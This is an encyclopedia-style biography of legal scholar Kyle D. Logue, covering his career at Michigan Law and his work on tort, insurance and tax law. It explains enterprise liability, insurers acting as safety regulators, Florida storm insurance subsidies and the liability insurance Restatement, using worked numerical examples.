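# Kyle D. Logue: career and work in insurance, tort and tax law

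## Education, legal practice and posts at Michigan

Kyle D. Logue is an American legal scholar who has taught at the University of Michigan Law School since 1993 and holds the Douglas A. Kahn Collegiate Professorship of Law. He works on tort, insurance and tax law. Tort law lets people who have suffered harm claim compensation from whoever is legally responsible, and insurance law governs the contracts under which people pay a premium so that someone else carries a loss. Logue mostly approaches all three fields through economics, studying how legal rules change what people do and who ends up bearing the cost.

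Insurance law is relevant to debates about artificial intelligence because much of the argument over AI liability concerns who should pay when a system injures someone and no one can show that anybody was careless. The developer, the business that used the system, the victim, or an insurer covering any of them could pay. Accidents with ordinary products raise the same question, and Logue has written about it since 1990, when he and Jon Hanson published an article on product accidents and health insurance. He took up self-driving cars in 2019 and AI in 2026.

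### Education and early career

Logue earned a BA with highest honors from Auburn University in Alabama in 1987 and a law degree (JD) from Yale in 1990, according to The University Record (2023), the University of Michigan's newspaper for faculty and staff. He then spent a year as a law clerk to Judge Patrick E. Higginbotham of the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Clerks research cases and help draft opinions, and many future law professors start this way. From 1991 to 1993 he practiced law at Sutherland, Asbill & Brennan in Atlanta.

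Michigan hired Logue as an assistant professor in 1993 and made him a full professor in 1998. In February 1998, while Congress was debating a national settlement with the tobacco companies, he testified before the US Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources on his own plan for compensating smokers, according to the Fall/Winter 1998 issue of the University of Michigan Law School's alumni magazine. A month later he gave a talk titled "How Best to Tax Cigarettes: Ex Ante or Ex Post?" An ex ante charge falls on each pack when it is sold, and an ex post charge falls on the manufacturer later, once smokers have become ill. Choosing between them involves both tax and tort law, which is typical of the problems Logue studies.

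### Chairs and deanships

Logue held the Wade H. and Dores M. McCree collegiate chair from 2006 to 2016 and has held the Douglas A. Kahn collegiate chair since then. A collegiate chair is an honor that the university adds to an existing professorship, and it carries no administrative office. The University Record therefore listed him in 2023 as "Douglas A. Kahn Collegiate Professor of Law and professor of law." Wade McCree was a federal judge and US Solicitor General who later taught at the school. Douglas Kahn was a tax scholar there and for some years Logue's colleague.

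Logue was also associate dean for academic affairs from 2006 to 2008, a job that at most American law schools involves managing the curriculum and deciding who teaches what. He was associate dean for faculty and research from January 2022 through 2023, according to his biography on the website of the Federalist Society, a national organization of conservative and libertarian lawyers.

Logue had been on the faculty for thirty years and was still in that second post, as one of the dean's deputies, when the dean, Mark West, came to the end of his term. The university's Board of Regents approved Logue as interim dean on October 19, 2023, effective January 1, 2024. West, who had worked with Logue since 1998, described him as "willing to do whatever Michigan Law needs" in Law Quadrangle's *In Service Around the World* (2023), the issue of the alumni magazine that reported the appointment.

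The search for the next dean took place while Logue held the post. Provost Laurie McCauley, the university's chief academic officer, appointed a committee of 17 faculty, staff, students and alumni and asked it for an unranked slate of candidates. Logue is not among the members listed in the University of Michigan's *Advisory committee named for Law School dean search* (2024). The committee worked with an executive search firm. In March 2025 the regents approved Neel U. Sukhatme, an economist and patent lawyer from Georgetown University, for a renewable five-year term. Logue's appointment was to last until the university had a new dean, which took eighteen months.

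In an interview for the *Summer 2024* issue of Law Quadrangle, Logue discussed his plans for the interim deanship, the school's relations with its alumni, and what he loves about the school. When he was appointed, he called Michigan Law his "academic home for many years" and said he wanted to build on its legacy. He gave the opening remarks when the Federalist Society held its 2025 National Student Symposium in Ann Arbor, a routine duty for the head of a host school.

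Logue served as interim dean until June 30, 2025, according to Michigan Law's *Neel U. Sukhatme Begins Service as the Law School's 19th Dean* (2025). Sukhatme took over the next day, according to the University of Michigan's *New Appointments* (2025). Logue returned to the faculty. Several online biographies, including the Federalist Society's, still call him interim dean.

### Teaching and co-authors

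Logue teaches torts, a first-year course for nearly every American law student, and a range of courses on tax and insurance. Tax was among his early subjects, and at the Law School's honors convocation in May 1998 he entertained the audience with an invented account of the "ideal" first day of Tax I. He wrote *Insurance Law and Policy* with Tom Baker and Chaim Saiman. It is one of the standard insurance casebooks, the collections of court decisions and commentary from which American law students learn a subject, and it reached its fifth edition in 2021.

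Insurance, tort and tax law are related because each can shift the cost of a misfortune from one person to others. A successful tort claim shifts it to the person responsible, insurance spreads it among everyone who pays premiums, and a publicly funded benefit spreads it among taxpayers. Logue has also written about legal transitions, the question of who should bear the loss when the law changes, such as when Congress withdraws a tax break that people had relied on.

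Logue has been a member of the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, since 2010. He was associate reporter, one of the two main drafters, for its restatement of the law of liability insurance, which the Institute finished in 2018.

Logue does much of his research with others, and has written repeatedly with three co-authors. He and Jon Hanson, who teaches at Harvard, wrote about product accidents and about cigarettes. He and Omri Ben-Shahar wrote about how insurers get their customers to take more care, and about what happens when the state subsidizes storm insurance. He and Ronen Avraham wrote about whether a government that wants to redistribute income should do so only through taxes or also through other legal rules.

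Ben-Shahar came to Michigan in 1998 as a visitor from Tel-Aviv University, where he was a professor of law and economics, and taught contracts in his first term. A year later, Law Quadrangle Notes (1999) introduced him among the school's new professors. Unlike Logue, he holds a doctorate in economics. The entry *Kyle D. Logue* in a database of law school deans lists only degrees from Auburn and Yale. Logue uses the kind of economics that American law schools adopted from the 1970s onward, in which lawyers reason about incentives, usually with simple numbers.

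### Who pays for a car crash

A hypothetical car crash can introduce the terms that Logue's arguments depend on. A woman drives into the back of a car waiting at a traffic light. The man in that car needs an operation, and he faces a $60,000 hospital bill and loses $20,000 in wages. Her car's ordinary brakes are in good order, but it lacks automatic emergency braking, which detects an obstacle and stops the car without the driver.

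Under the rule of negligence, she owes him the $80,000 only if she failed to take reasonable care. Economists treat reasonable care as a comparison of costs, which American lawyers call the Hand formula, after Judge Learned Hand. A person is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose slowing down on that stretch of road would have taken $3 worth of her time and cut the chance of this crash by one in 10,000. The expected saving is $80,000 divided by 10,000, or $8. Since $3 is less than $8, she is liable if she did not slow down. If she was already driving slowly and watching the road, she owes nothing and he bears the loss.

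The prospect of having to pay gives her a reason to drive more safely. This effect of expected legal costs on behavior is called deterrence, and it can affect both her care level and her activity level. Her care level is how much precaution she takes on each trip, including her speed, her distance from the car in front and whether she looks at her phone. Her activity level is how much she drives. Negligence is much better at encouraging care than at limiting activity, because a court will look closely at how she drove that evening but will hardly ever consider whether she needed to make the trip. Someone who drives 30,000 careful miles a year puts other people at roughly three times the risk of someone who drives 10,000 careful miles, yet neither owes anything for the crashes that happen despite their care.

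Enterprise liability would make the manufacturer of her car pay, whether or not the company was at fault or the car had a defect. This goes well beyond current American products liability law, under which an injured person must generally prove a defect. Suppose that one in every 1,000 cars of this model injures somebody this way during its lifetime, and that the manufacturer can therefore expect to pay $80 for each car it sells. If emergency braking costs $30 per car and prevents half of these crashes, it saves $40 per car in expected claims, so the manufacturer has a reason to install it without waiting for a lawsuit. Under negligence, the injured man would have to persuade a court that leaving the system out was unreasonable, which would take engineers, documents and a good deal of money.

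The remaining $40 of expected claims goes into the price of the car, along with the $30 for the brakes. A higher price means that people buy somewhat fewer cars, so enterprise liability also affects the activity level, at least the number of cars sold. It controls the number of miles driven only crudely, since the manufacturer charges the same price to a retiree who drives to church and to a sales representative who spends most days on the highway. Also, if the manufacturer pays for every crash, the woman herself has less to lose by driving badly, unless the law leaves some of the cost with careless drivers.

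In practice, insurers pay most of the money. If the woman is negligent, her liability insurance normally pays for the harm she causes to other people. That weakens deterrence, because she no longer bears the full cost of her mistakes. Insured people tend to take less care for this reason, which is called moral hazard. Insurers can counter it by making the customer pay the first part of a loss, raising the premium after a crash, or refusing to renew the policy.

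The man's own health insurer pays the hospital and, if he has disability cover, that policy replaces part of his wages. This is first-party insurance, which covers a person's own losses regardless of who was at fault. For him it is the quickest way to get the money. Moral hazard is probably weaker here than with liability insurance, since few people become reckless about injuring themselves because an insurer will pay for their treatment.

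But his health insurer's payment does not by itself make the woman drive more slowly or the manufacturer fit better brakes. The insurer can sometimes recover its money from a driver who was negligent. If nobody was negligent, everyone in the insurance pool pays a little more. The man's premium does not depend on which car he chose or how many miles he drives, so he too can pass part of the cost of his driving to strangers. Hanson and Logue called this shifting of costs the first-party insurance externality, and their 1990 case for enterprise liability started from it.

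## Theoretical articles on product accidents, tax and redistribution

An early draft of *The First-Party Insurance Externality*, which Logue wrote with Jon Hanson, won Yale Law School's John M. Olin Prize in 1989, while Logue was still a student there. The final article came out in November 1990, when both were clerking for federal judges. It defended enterprise liability, which most economists in the field then wanted to move away from (Hanson and Logue 1990). The form of liability it proposed would protect even careless users, and buyers could not sign that protection away.

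### Why insured buyers choose riskier products

Hanson and Logue argued that nearly all consumers have some health, disability or life insurance, so an insurer pays much of the cost when a product injures them. They examined policies, telephoned underwriters and actuaries, and found that premiums hardly ever rise when somebody buys a dangerous product. Some insurers asked applicants whether they smoked, but not which brand or how much, so an occasional smoker of ultra-light cigarettes paid the same as someone who smoked four packs a day. Insurers did not charge extra for a slippery bathtub or give a discount for an iron that switches itself off.

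Insurers have good reasons for this. Suppose each can of tuna adds ten cents to a person's expected accident costs. An insurer that wanted to charge for this would have to ask customers how many cans they planned to eat, and a customer who expected to eat 100 could save $10 by lying. A tuna company that had to pay for the accidents could instead add ten cents to the price of each can. Research into product safety also brings an insurer little profit. If an insurer discovers that one type of lawnmower causes $50 less in injuries than another and offers a $50 discount to people who own the safer type, competitors can copy the discount without paying for the research. The manufacturer of the more dangerous mower may then improve it, and the insurer's information loses its value.

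In an invented example, a company can make a product in two designs. Design A costs $100 to make and causes $30 of injuries on average, while design B costs $110 and causes $15. Design B has the lower total cost, at $125 against $130. But a buyer whose insurer pays for injuries and charges the same premium for either design compares $100 with $110 and picks A. Under enterprise liability, the manufacturer pays for the injuries, competition sets the prices at $130 and $125, and the same buyer picks B.

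An uninsured buyer who knew the risks would also have picked B, even without liability law, because she would have had to pay for any injuries herself. An insured buyer would have done the same if her insurer charged $30 for owning A and $15 for owning B. In practice many buyers do not know the risks, and Hanson and Logue thought this made their case stronger. If shoppers cannot tell a safe mousetrap from a dangerous one, a company that spends money on safety cannot charge more for its traps and loses business to a company that spends nothing. Once the price includes the cost of injuries, shoppers can choose the better trap by looking at the price.

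Guido Calabresi, a pioneer of the economic analysis of accidents, warned in 1970 that insurance would weaken deterrence if insurers sorted their customers too broadly. Later economists mostly worried about insurance for the people who cause accidents and, on Hanson and Logue's reading, assumed that victims' insurance caused no problems. Steven Shavell assumed in one article that victims could not affect the risk, and in another that their insurers could observe their precautions at no cost. William Landes and Richard Posner treated insured consumers as indifferent to risk, and concluded that existing products liability law was generally efficient.

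George Priest, who later criticized the restatement that Logue helped draft, thought manufacturers should pay only when they had been negligent. Any stricter rule makes people buy accident insurance along with the product, and Priest held that consumers could get this insurance more efficiently from their own insurers. Those insurers can sort applicants by age, income and occupation, and discourage carelessness with deductibles. A manufacturer has to charge everyone the same price, so a poor buyer pays as much as a rich one for insurance that would replace a smaller income.

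Hanson and Logue answered that most Americans with private health insurance got it through employers' group plans, which did little sorting. They also thought that manufacturers sorted customers better than Priest allowed. Golfers tend to earn more than bowlers, for example, and richer golfers buy different balls from poorer ones. This second point is not very convincing for ladders or drugs, which people of all incomes buy. Hanson and Logue acknowledged that only evidence could settle which system provided better insurance, and they based their case on deterrence.

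### Negligence and the careless user

In principle, a company that sells A instead of B is negligent under the Hand formula, because the extra $10 that B costs would prevent $15 of injuries. But to reach that result, a court would have to estimate the production costs, accident costs and value to buyers of each possible design. Hanson and Logue, like several scholars before them, thought courts could not do this.

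Even if a court got every figure right and the manufacturer took the right level of care, negligence law would leave the activity level too high. The manufacturer of B is not negligent, so it owes nothing for the remaining $15 of injuries and can sell at $110. Someone who values the product at $115 will buy it, although making it and paying for the injuries costs $125. Under enterprise liability, the price would be $125 and that person would not buy it.

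Under the proposal, careless victims would recover in full. Many legal systems have allowed manufacturers to argue that the victim was also careless, a defense called contributory negligence, and Landes, Posner and Shavell all expected it to make consumers take care. Hanson and Logue replied that a careless user's health insurer still pays her medical bills if she loses in court, so the defense gives her little reason to be more careful.

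The defense does affect the manufacturer. In another invented example, a mower causes $25 of injuries on average, which users could prevent with $4 worth of attention or the manufacturer could prevent with a $10 guard. Attention is the cheaper precaution, but insured users do not take it. If their carelessness is a defense, the manufacturer owes nothing and leaves the guard off. Without the defense, it fits the guard, which saves a net $15 per mower.

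Hanson and Logue accepted that enterprise liability would still do nothing to make those users more careful. They thought users would still show some restraint, because money cannot fully make up for pain and lawsuits are costly and uncertain. In their illustration, a person who faces a $10,000 loss, $3,000 in legal costs and an 80 percent chance of winning can expect to recover only $5,600. This defense is awkward because it relies on a compensation scheme failing to compensate people fully.

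Hanson and Logue counted heavy use of a product as part of the problem of careless users. A uniform price does little to discourage heavy use, and they thought neither rule could solve the problem. They made a partial exception for car insurance, because car insurers do consider the vehicle, the driver's age and the driving record. They thought economists had overlooked the externality partly because economists took car insurance as typical. Logue later returned to the argument in his work on vehicles and AI.

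Health insurers do not cover pain and grief, and some economists doubted that consumers would want to buy insurance against them. Making manufacturers pay for these losses forces buyers to purchase that cover through higher prices. But a manufacturer that does not pay for them has too little reason to make its products safe. Hanson and Logue favored making manufacturers pay, but admitted that better deterrence might come with worse insurance.

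Administrative costs are a more serious gap. Hanson and Logue set them aside in a footnote, saying that theory alone could not establish which rule would cost more to run. Enterprise liability simplifies each case because victims don't have to prove negligence or a defect, but they must still prove that the product caused the injury, and the rule allows many more claims. In the first example, switching from A to B saves $5. Hanson and Logue put a victim's legal costs at roughly 30 percent of the claim. For B's $15 of injuries, that is $4.50, which is nearly the whole saving even before counting the manufacturer's legal costs.

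Routine claims might well settle for less than that, and there is a further gain when people stop buying products that are worth less to them than they cost. Still, a health insurer can pay a hospital without lawyers. Under the proposal, the insurer would then recover its money from the manufacturer so that consumers did not pay twice for the same cover, which would add another round of claims. Hanson and Logue called their conclusions preliminary and said they had not proved that enterprise liability was always best. They had a strong case that economists could not assume the externality away, but they lacked the figures needed to tell whether it is large enough to justify the extra claims.

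Hanson and Logue later wrote about cigarettes, whose manufacturers had long seemed almost immune to tort claims. In *The Costs of Cigarettes* (1998), they challenged the view that existing regulation was sufficient because smokers already understood the risks and smoking saved other people at least as much as it cost them. They argued for charging manufacturers after smokers had become ill, and developed the idea into a plan for federal regulation with Michael Zamore in *Smokers' Compensation*.

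### Who should lose when Congress changes a tax rule

In *Tax Transitions, Opportunistic Retroactivity, and the Benefits of Government Precommitment*, Logue (1996) asked who should bear the loss when Congress withdraws a tax break on which people have relied. The standard illustration is the federal tax exemption for interest on state and local bonds. An investor might pay $1,000 for a bond that will pay $50 a year forever, tax free, when other investments also return 5 percent after tax. If Congress then taxes the interest at 30 percent, she keeps $35 a year and the bond is worth $700. Congress could spare her the $300 loss by continuing to apply the old rule to existing bonds, a practice lawyers call grandfathering.

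Michael Graetz in 1977 and Louis Kaplow in 1986 had argued that Congress should generally not do this. Investors already bear the risk that their costs will rise or that customers' tastes will change, so they have a reason to plan for it. Graetz and Kaplow saw a change in the law as a similar risk. Compensating people for it encourages them to ignore it, much as insurance can encourage carelessness. Graetz would have allowed Congress to delay or phase in a change that caused very large losses. Kaplow later wrote that readers had sometimes missed the qualifications in his 1986 article, and partly blamed his own "carelessness."

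Logue accepted that retroactive changes could be efficient in some cases, such as correcting an obvious drafting error. He objected to them for incentive subsidies, his term for tax breaks that Congress creates to encourage a particular investment. Investors who think that Congress may withdraw a credit after they have spent their money will demand a larger credit at the start. Logue called this extra cost the default premium. If investors care only about the average return, Congress has to offer 1/(1 − p) dollars for every dollar of inducement, where p is their estimate of the chance that it will repeal the credit without protecting them. If p is 20 percent, Congress has to offer $1.25 to have the effect of $1. Logue expected investors to set p high because Congress itself decides whether to repeal the credit.

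A government can save money by giving up some of its freedom to change policy. Logue compared tax credits with government contracts. If Congress wants more low-income housing, it can hire developers or offer a credit to anyone who builds. Once the buildings are up, Congress has a reason to spend the money on something else. If it does this to a developer with a contract, the government generally has to pay damages, and Logue argued that people who built in reliance on the credit should have similar protection.

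Logue would have protected them even if Congress found that the subsidy had been a mistake from the start. Lawmakers who must bear the cost of a bad subsidy have more reason to study it before they enact it. He saw a better case for leaving the loss with a manufacturer whose product the government bans as dangerous, since the manufacturer usually knows most about the danger.

Congress can repeal the tax subsidies it promises, so Logue looked for ways to make those promises more credible. Congress could write an expiry date into each subsidy, or pay the whole credit in the year of the investment. It could also give the Treasury more control over tax subsidies, as it has given the Federal Reserve control over the money supply. Logue found no case in which Congress had repealed a tax break before its stated expiry date. If that record is a guide, an expiry date may be enough, and Congress would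 not need to give the Treasury more control.

This argument depends heavily on the comparison with contracts. Logue did not measure the default premium or the disadvantage to Congress of losing flexibility, and said that doing so would be an enormous task. He reasoned that because hardly anyone objects to holding the government to its contracts, the benefits there presumably outweigh the drawbacks, and that the same should be true of incentive subsidies. But people may support that rule because they think it unfair to break a negotiated bargain, and someone who claims a tax credit has not negotiated one.

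### Taxes, legal rules and inequality

Logue's next theoretical debate was also with Kaplow and Shavell. They had argued that governments should redistribute income only through taxes and benefits, and should design other legal rules to be efficient. Their main reason is known as double distortion. According to *Why the legal system is not necessarily less efficient*, a paper critical of their view, the idea is that a redistributive legal rule causes the distortion that comes with any redistribution, plus "an additional distortion all its own."

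If courts made rich drivers pay $2 for every $1 of harm they caused, while poor drivers paid $1, earning more would mean paying higher damages, which would discourage work as an income tax does. Rich drivers would also be too cautious, because it would be worth spending up to $2 to prevent $1 of harm. An income tax that took the same amount from the rich would discourage work about as much, but it would not affect how they drove.

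In *Revisiting the Roles of Legal Rules and Tax Rules in Income Redistribution* (2004), a reply to Kaplow and Shavell, Logue, Ronen Avraham and David Fortus agreed that taxes and transfers should generally be the main way to reduce income inequality, though with "some significant qualifications." They conceded that legal rules redistribute haphazardly. A tort rule that favors poor victims, for example, helps only those whom a rich person happens to injure. They also conceded that parties to a contract can often undo a redistributive rule by changing the price. If a court gives poor tenants more rights against their landlords, the landlords can raise the rent. Drivers who collide have no contract, so a tort rule can shift money between them more easily.

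The point about prices also applies to enterprise liability, the rule Hanson and Logue proposed in 1990. The rule depends on manufacturers adding the cost of injuries to their prices. Buyers as a group therefore pay for the compensation they receive, so the rule cannot do much to make poor consumers richer.

Inequality has sources other than income, however, and Logue and Avraham (2003), in *Redistributing Optimally*, considered insurance alongside tax and legal rules. Insurance moves money to people who have suffered a misfortune, whatever their income. If two people each earn $50,000 but one has an illness that costs $15,000 a year, a tax on earnings alone charges them the same. Health insurance can make up the difference if the sick person was able to buy it in time. If no insurer would cover the illness, perhaps because the person was born with it, the case for a legal rule that makes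 others share the cost is stronger. That rule would still have to work better than a government benefit paid directly to people with the illness.

Scholars are still working out when legal rules should redistribute. Goldin and Liscow (2026), in *When Should the Legal System Help Redistribute Income?*, identified conditions in which an inefficient rule can be the right choice even though the government can tax income. These include tax evasion and people's failure to notice the incentives that legal rules create. For instance, a rich driver who never thinks about accident damages when deciding how much to work will not work less because of them.

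## Studies of insurers and the restatement of insurance law

In 1990 Hanson and Logue described health insurers that charged the same premium whatever products their customers bought. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Logue looked at insurers that find out more about their customers. They argued that insurers in several industries already set and enforce safety standards, sometimes better than government agencies or courts do. Ben-Shahar and Logue expected most readers to find this counterintuitive, because economists associate insurance with moral hazard.

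### Insurers as safety regulators

Insurers lose money when they misjudge risks, so they collect information when they sell a policy and when a customer makes a claim, and they share figures with other insurers through industry rating bureaus. Courts, by contrast, see only the evidence the two sides bring to a single case, and agencies often inspect only a small sample of the businesses they oversee. Insurers also have a financial reason to use their information to prevent accidents. Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer saves money on every accident that does not happen, and an insurer that finds a cheap way to prevent accidents can charge less than its competitors.

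The premium is an insurer's most basic tool. In a shorter version of the article, which the Cato Institute published, Ben-Shahar and Logue contrasted premiums with a government safety mandate. Suppose sprinklers cost $150 a year and reduce expected fire losses by $200 in an old wooden house but only $60 in a new brick one. A law requiring sprinklers in every house wastes $90 a year on the brick house. If an insurer instead offers discounts of $200 and $60, only the owner of the wooden house will install sprinklers.

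Car insurers raise premiums for drivers who have crashes, and they often took 20 percent off for a Lojack, a transmitter that helps to recover a stolen car. Lojacks also deter thieves from stealing other people's cars. The buyer cannot charge those owners for the benefit, but an insurer that covers many of their cars gains from it. Liability insurers can also charge more for a heavy SUV, which protects its occupants but does more damage to everyone else.

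Insurers can also attach conditions to a policy, inspect the customer's premises or refuse cover. Pollution insurers send engineers to see how a landfill operates, and generally exclude gradual leaks because the customer is likely to know about them. Refusal can be a severe penalty. Most states require drivers to carry liability insurance, and mortgage lenders require homeowners' insurance, so a person no insurer will accept may be unable to drive legally or buy a house.

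After an accident, claims adjusters turn the vague standard of reasonable care into simple rules. For instance, they usually presume that the driver behind is at fault in a rear-end collision, and do not ask what each precaution would have cost. Such rules are crude, but they are cheap to apply and drivers can understand them.

The industry also pays for safety research. Its Insurance Institute for Highway Safety crash-tests new cars and publishes the ratings, and car insurers lobbied for mandatory airbags. Homeowners' insurers give discounts for smoke detectors, storm shutters and metal clips that hold roofs down in hurricanes. They fund a laboratory that subjects buildings to artificial storms, and they rate local building codes and how well towns enforce them. A poor rating can raise premiums in that town. Ben-Shahar and Logue thought this put pressure on local officials, who otherwise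 hear mostly from builders who want weaker codes. *Outsourcing Regulation* covers homeowners' insurance more fully.

### Whether insurance makes people safer

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz rejected much of this in 2022. They agreed that insurers try to limit moral hazard, but argued that these efforts mostly contain a problem that insurance created. Suppose a restaurant without insurance has a 1 percent chance of a fire each year. The owner buys a policy and becomes careless, and the chance rises to 1.5 percent. The insurer then offers a discount for cleaning the kitchen ducts, which lowers the chance to 1.2 percent. The insurer pays fewer claims because of the discount, but a fire is still more likely than it was before the owner bought insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz thought insurers faced serious obstacles to doing any better.

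Most of the examples in *Outsourcing Regulation* cannot settle the disagreement, because they show that insurers encourage precautions but not how careful the same customers would have been without insurance. A car owner without theft insurance might never have bought a Lojack, but might have rented a garage. The crash tests and the airbag campaign are better evidence for Ben-Shahar and Logue, because even careful drivers could hardly have organized either on their own.

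The article also reported a study that compared fuel storage tank accidents under government cleanup funds and under private insurance. Accidents fell by more than 20 percent when a change in the law forced tank owners to move from the funds to private insurance with risk-based premiums. The estimated benefit in Michigan alone was 3,000 fewer leaks over eight years and $400 million less in cleanup costs, or about $133,000 per avoided leak. This is good evidence that risk-based premiums work better than government cover without them. It does not establish that tank owners with private insurance are more careful than owners with none, which Abraham and Schwarcz doubted.

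Evidence about drivers has a similar limit. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) reviewed studies on both sides of the debate. In one, drivers who let their insurer monitor them were already safer than average and became 30 percent safer. Ben-Shahar (2023) estimated that such tracking could save thousands of lives. But the monitored drivers would have had insurance with or without monitoring. Another study Trout cited examined what happens when more drivers buy car insurance, and found strong evidence of moral hazard.

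Ben-Shahar and Logue had also expected no-fault car insurance, under which injured people claim mainly from their own insurers, to weaken the incentive to drive safely. According to Trout, the many studies comparing no-fault states with others have found no conclusive evidence of higher accident rates under no-fault. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI products, concluded that insurers put much more effort into large commercial customers than into consumers and small businesses. If so, the argument of *Outsourcing Regulation* is more convincing for factory insurance than for home insurance.

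Liability insurers can also save money without preventing any harm. Trout cited research finding that insurers who cover employers against discrimination claims mostly coach them on avoiding lawsuits, and that cyber insurers hire lawyers who keep damaging information hidden. Ronen Avraham, another of Logue's co-authors, went further with Ariel Porat in *The Dark Side of Insurance* (2023), arguing that each insurer wants its own customers to have fewer accidents, but that insurers as a group need plenty of risk, since otherwise nobody would buy insurance.

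Logue had conceded much of this himself. In *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate* (2015), he called the account of insurers as regulators "the most optimistic version" and listed its limits. Many insurers barely adjust premiums to their customers' choices, and since policies usually last a year, an insurer has little reason to care about losses that occur after the policy ends. He also found that insurers do surprisingly little direct regulation, such as inspecting a business and telling it what to change.

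Tort law may be partly responsible. A bystander in the United States generally has no duty to rescue a drowning stranger, but one who starts a rescue must use reasonable care. Courts have extended this rule to safety inspections. If an insurer inspects a factory carelessly and a visitor is later hurt, the visitor may be able to sue the insurer. The insurer would not have faced that claim if it had never inspected the factory. Officials at some large insurers told Logue that the risk of such lawsuits made them reluctant to get involved in their customers' safety decisions. He could not verify this without data that insurers generally refuse to share.

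Some states have passed laws that protect insurers from these claims. This protection would encourage more inspections, but it would also remove a reason to do them well. Logue also considered the opposite remedy, a duty on insurers to recommend precautions whenever reasonable care requires it. Such a duty could raise premiums or lead some insurers to leave the market.

### Subsidized storm insurance in Florida

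Premiums can discourage people from building in dangerous places only if they reflect the danger. In *The Perverse Effects of Subsidized Weather Insurance* (2016), Ben-Shahar and Logue examined what happens when the government keeps premiums low. They studied the federal National Flood Insurance Program and Citizens Property Insurance Corporation, a company owned by the state of Florida that insures homeowners against wind damage.

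According to the R Street Institute's *New study shows how Florida Citizens subsidizes the rich*, they obtained details of individual Florida policies from Citizens through public records requests. The federal flood data contained only county totals. The subsidy is the difference between the premium needed to cover the risk and the premium the homeowner pays. If covering a house near the beach requires a premium of $5,000 a year and the owner pays $3,000, the subsidy is $2,000.

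The largest subsidies for storm insurance went to affluent owners, although politicians often defend cheap coverage as help for people who could not otherwise afford to stay in their homes. *Under the Weather* (Ben-Shahar and Logue 2015), written for a Columbia Law School blog, reports that in some estimates a 1 percent increase in household wealth went with an increase of more than 1 percent in the subsidy. Some increase is expected, because expensive houses cost more to insure. If Citizens undercharged everyone by 40 percent and premiums rose in line with wealth, a 1 percent increase in wealth would bring 1 percent more subsidy. The larger increase means that richer households also receive more in proportion to their wealth, probably because so many of them live close to the sea.

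The flood program had a similar pattern. The R Street Institute reported that about 40 percent of the subsidized coastal properties were worth more than $500,000 and about 12 percent more than $1 million. Nearly a quarter were not the owner's main home. Taxpayers fund the subsidies, so people of modest means who live inland help pay for them.

Ben-Shahar and Logue also claimed that the subsidies cause too much building and rebuilding on coasts prone to storms and erosion. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a subsidy of $2,000 a year is worth $40,000 if buyers expect it to last, so they can pay that much more for a house by the beach, and developers will build more of them. This does not show how much extra building the subsidies cause, and the evidence on that is weaker than the evidence on who gains from them.

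Ending the subsidies would raise the problem of legal transitions that Logue had studied in the 1990s. The owner in this example would lose about $40,000, even if she had paid that much extra for the house. Logue's argument for protecting investors would not help her much, because it applied to subsidies meant as incentives, while subsidized storm insurance is supposed to help people who already live in the area.

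Private insurers may not solve the problem of climate risk. *The Regulatory Paradox of Climate Insurance* (2026) describes how homeowners' insurers promote stronger buildings and charge premiums that reflect this risk, but also restructure their business in ways that shift more of it onto policyholders and the public.

### State laws on discrimination by insurers

Charging people according to their risk means treating them differently, which can be unfair even when the risk estimates are accurate. Logue studied this problem with Avraham and with Schwarcz, who later wrote against regulation by insurance. For *Understanding Insurance Antidiscrimination Laws* (2014), they and a team of law students and librarians collected the laws on insurance discrimination from all fifty states and Washington, D.C. Federal law leaves most of this subject to the states, and nobody had compiled all of their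 laws before.

They coded the laws for five types of insurance (health, life, disability, auto, and property and casualty, which includes homeowners' cover) and nine characteristics (age, gender, sexual orientation, race, religion, national origin, genetics, zip code and credit score). That makes 45 combinations in each of 51 jurisdictions, or 2,295 in all. A state might expressly permit insurers to use a characteristic, have no law about it, limit its use or ban it. They scored the laws by strictness to compare averages.

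Before presenting the results, they predicted that states would regulate weakly where a ban would cause severe adverse selection, the tendency of people who know they are bad risks to buy more insurance. The clearest case is age in life insurance, because people know their own age and a company that had to charge 30-year-olds and 80-year-olds the same premium would attract too many 80-year-olds. They also expected stricter laws for characteristics that people cannot control, and complete bans on the use of race, religion and national origin everywhere.

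The last prediction was wrong, although many insurance scholars had believed the same thing. More than half of the jurisdictions had no ban on using race in life, health or disability insurance. Twenty-three states had none for auto insurance, and seventeen had none for property and casualty insurance. Bans on other characteristics were rarer still:

| Characteristic | Type of insurance | States with a ban |
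|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | Health | 15 |
| Gender | Auto | 9 |
| Age | Auto | 9 |
| Genetic tests | Disability | 6 |
| Zip code | Property and casualty | 2 (Massachusetts and Mississippi) |

The study counted laws and did not examine premiums, so it does not show whether insurers in states without a ban charge by race. Insurers may avoid a practice because it would disgrace them or because another law forbids it. Federal law already barred health insurers from using gender or genetic information, for example, so a gap in a state's health insurance law might make little difference. The study did show that state insurance law often lacked the protection many experts took for granted.

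### The Restatement of liability insurance law

Logue's largest project on insurance law was a set of rules for courts on liability insurance, which the American Law Institute began in 2010 with Tom Baker of the University of Pennsylvania as reporter and Logue as associate reporter. The Institute's restatements organize state court decisions into numbered rules with explanations. They are not binding, but judges often follow them. Baker is also Logue's co-author on the casebook *Insurance Law and Policy*.

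The project began as a set of "principles," which can recommend reforms more freely, and became a restatement in 2014. Insurers complained that it still contained too much reform. The Institute postponed a final vote in 2017. The reporters then dropped a proposal that would have let courts look beyond the plain meaning of a policy more easily, and returned to the conventional rule. The Institute approved the text in May 2018.

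One disputed rule concerns settlements. Suppose a driver with $100,000 of liability cover has badly injured a cyclist. The cyclist has a 50 percent chance of winning $400,000 at trial, but offers to settle for $100,000. The insurer usually controls the defense, and it would rather go to trial, where its expected cost is only $50,000 (leaving aside legal fees) because its liability stops at the policy limit. But the driver would much rather settle, because at trial she has a 50 percent chance of owing the other $300,000 herself.

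Section 24 of the Restatement requires the insurer to decide as a reasonable insurer would if it had to pay the whole judgment. The expected judgment is $200,000, so the insurer should accept the offer. If it refuses and the cyclist wins, the insurer owes the full $400,000, whatever the policy limit. Courts had long recognized some duty to settle, but many required the customer to prove bad faith, which can be harder than proving the insurer's decision was unreasonable.

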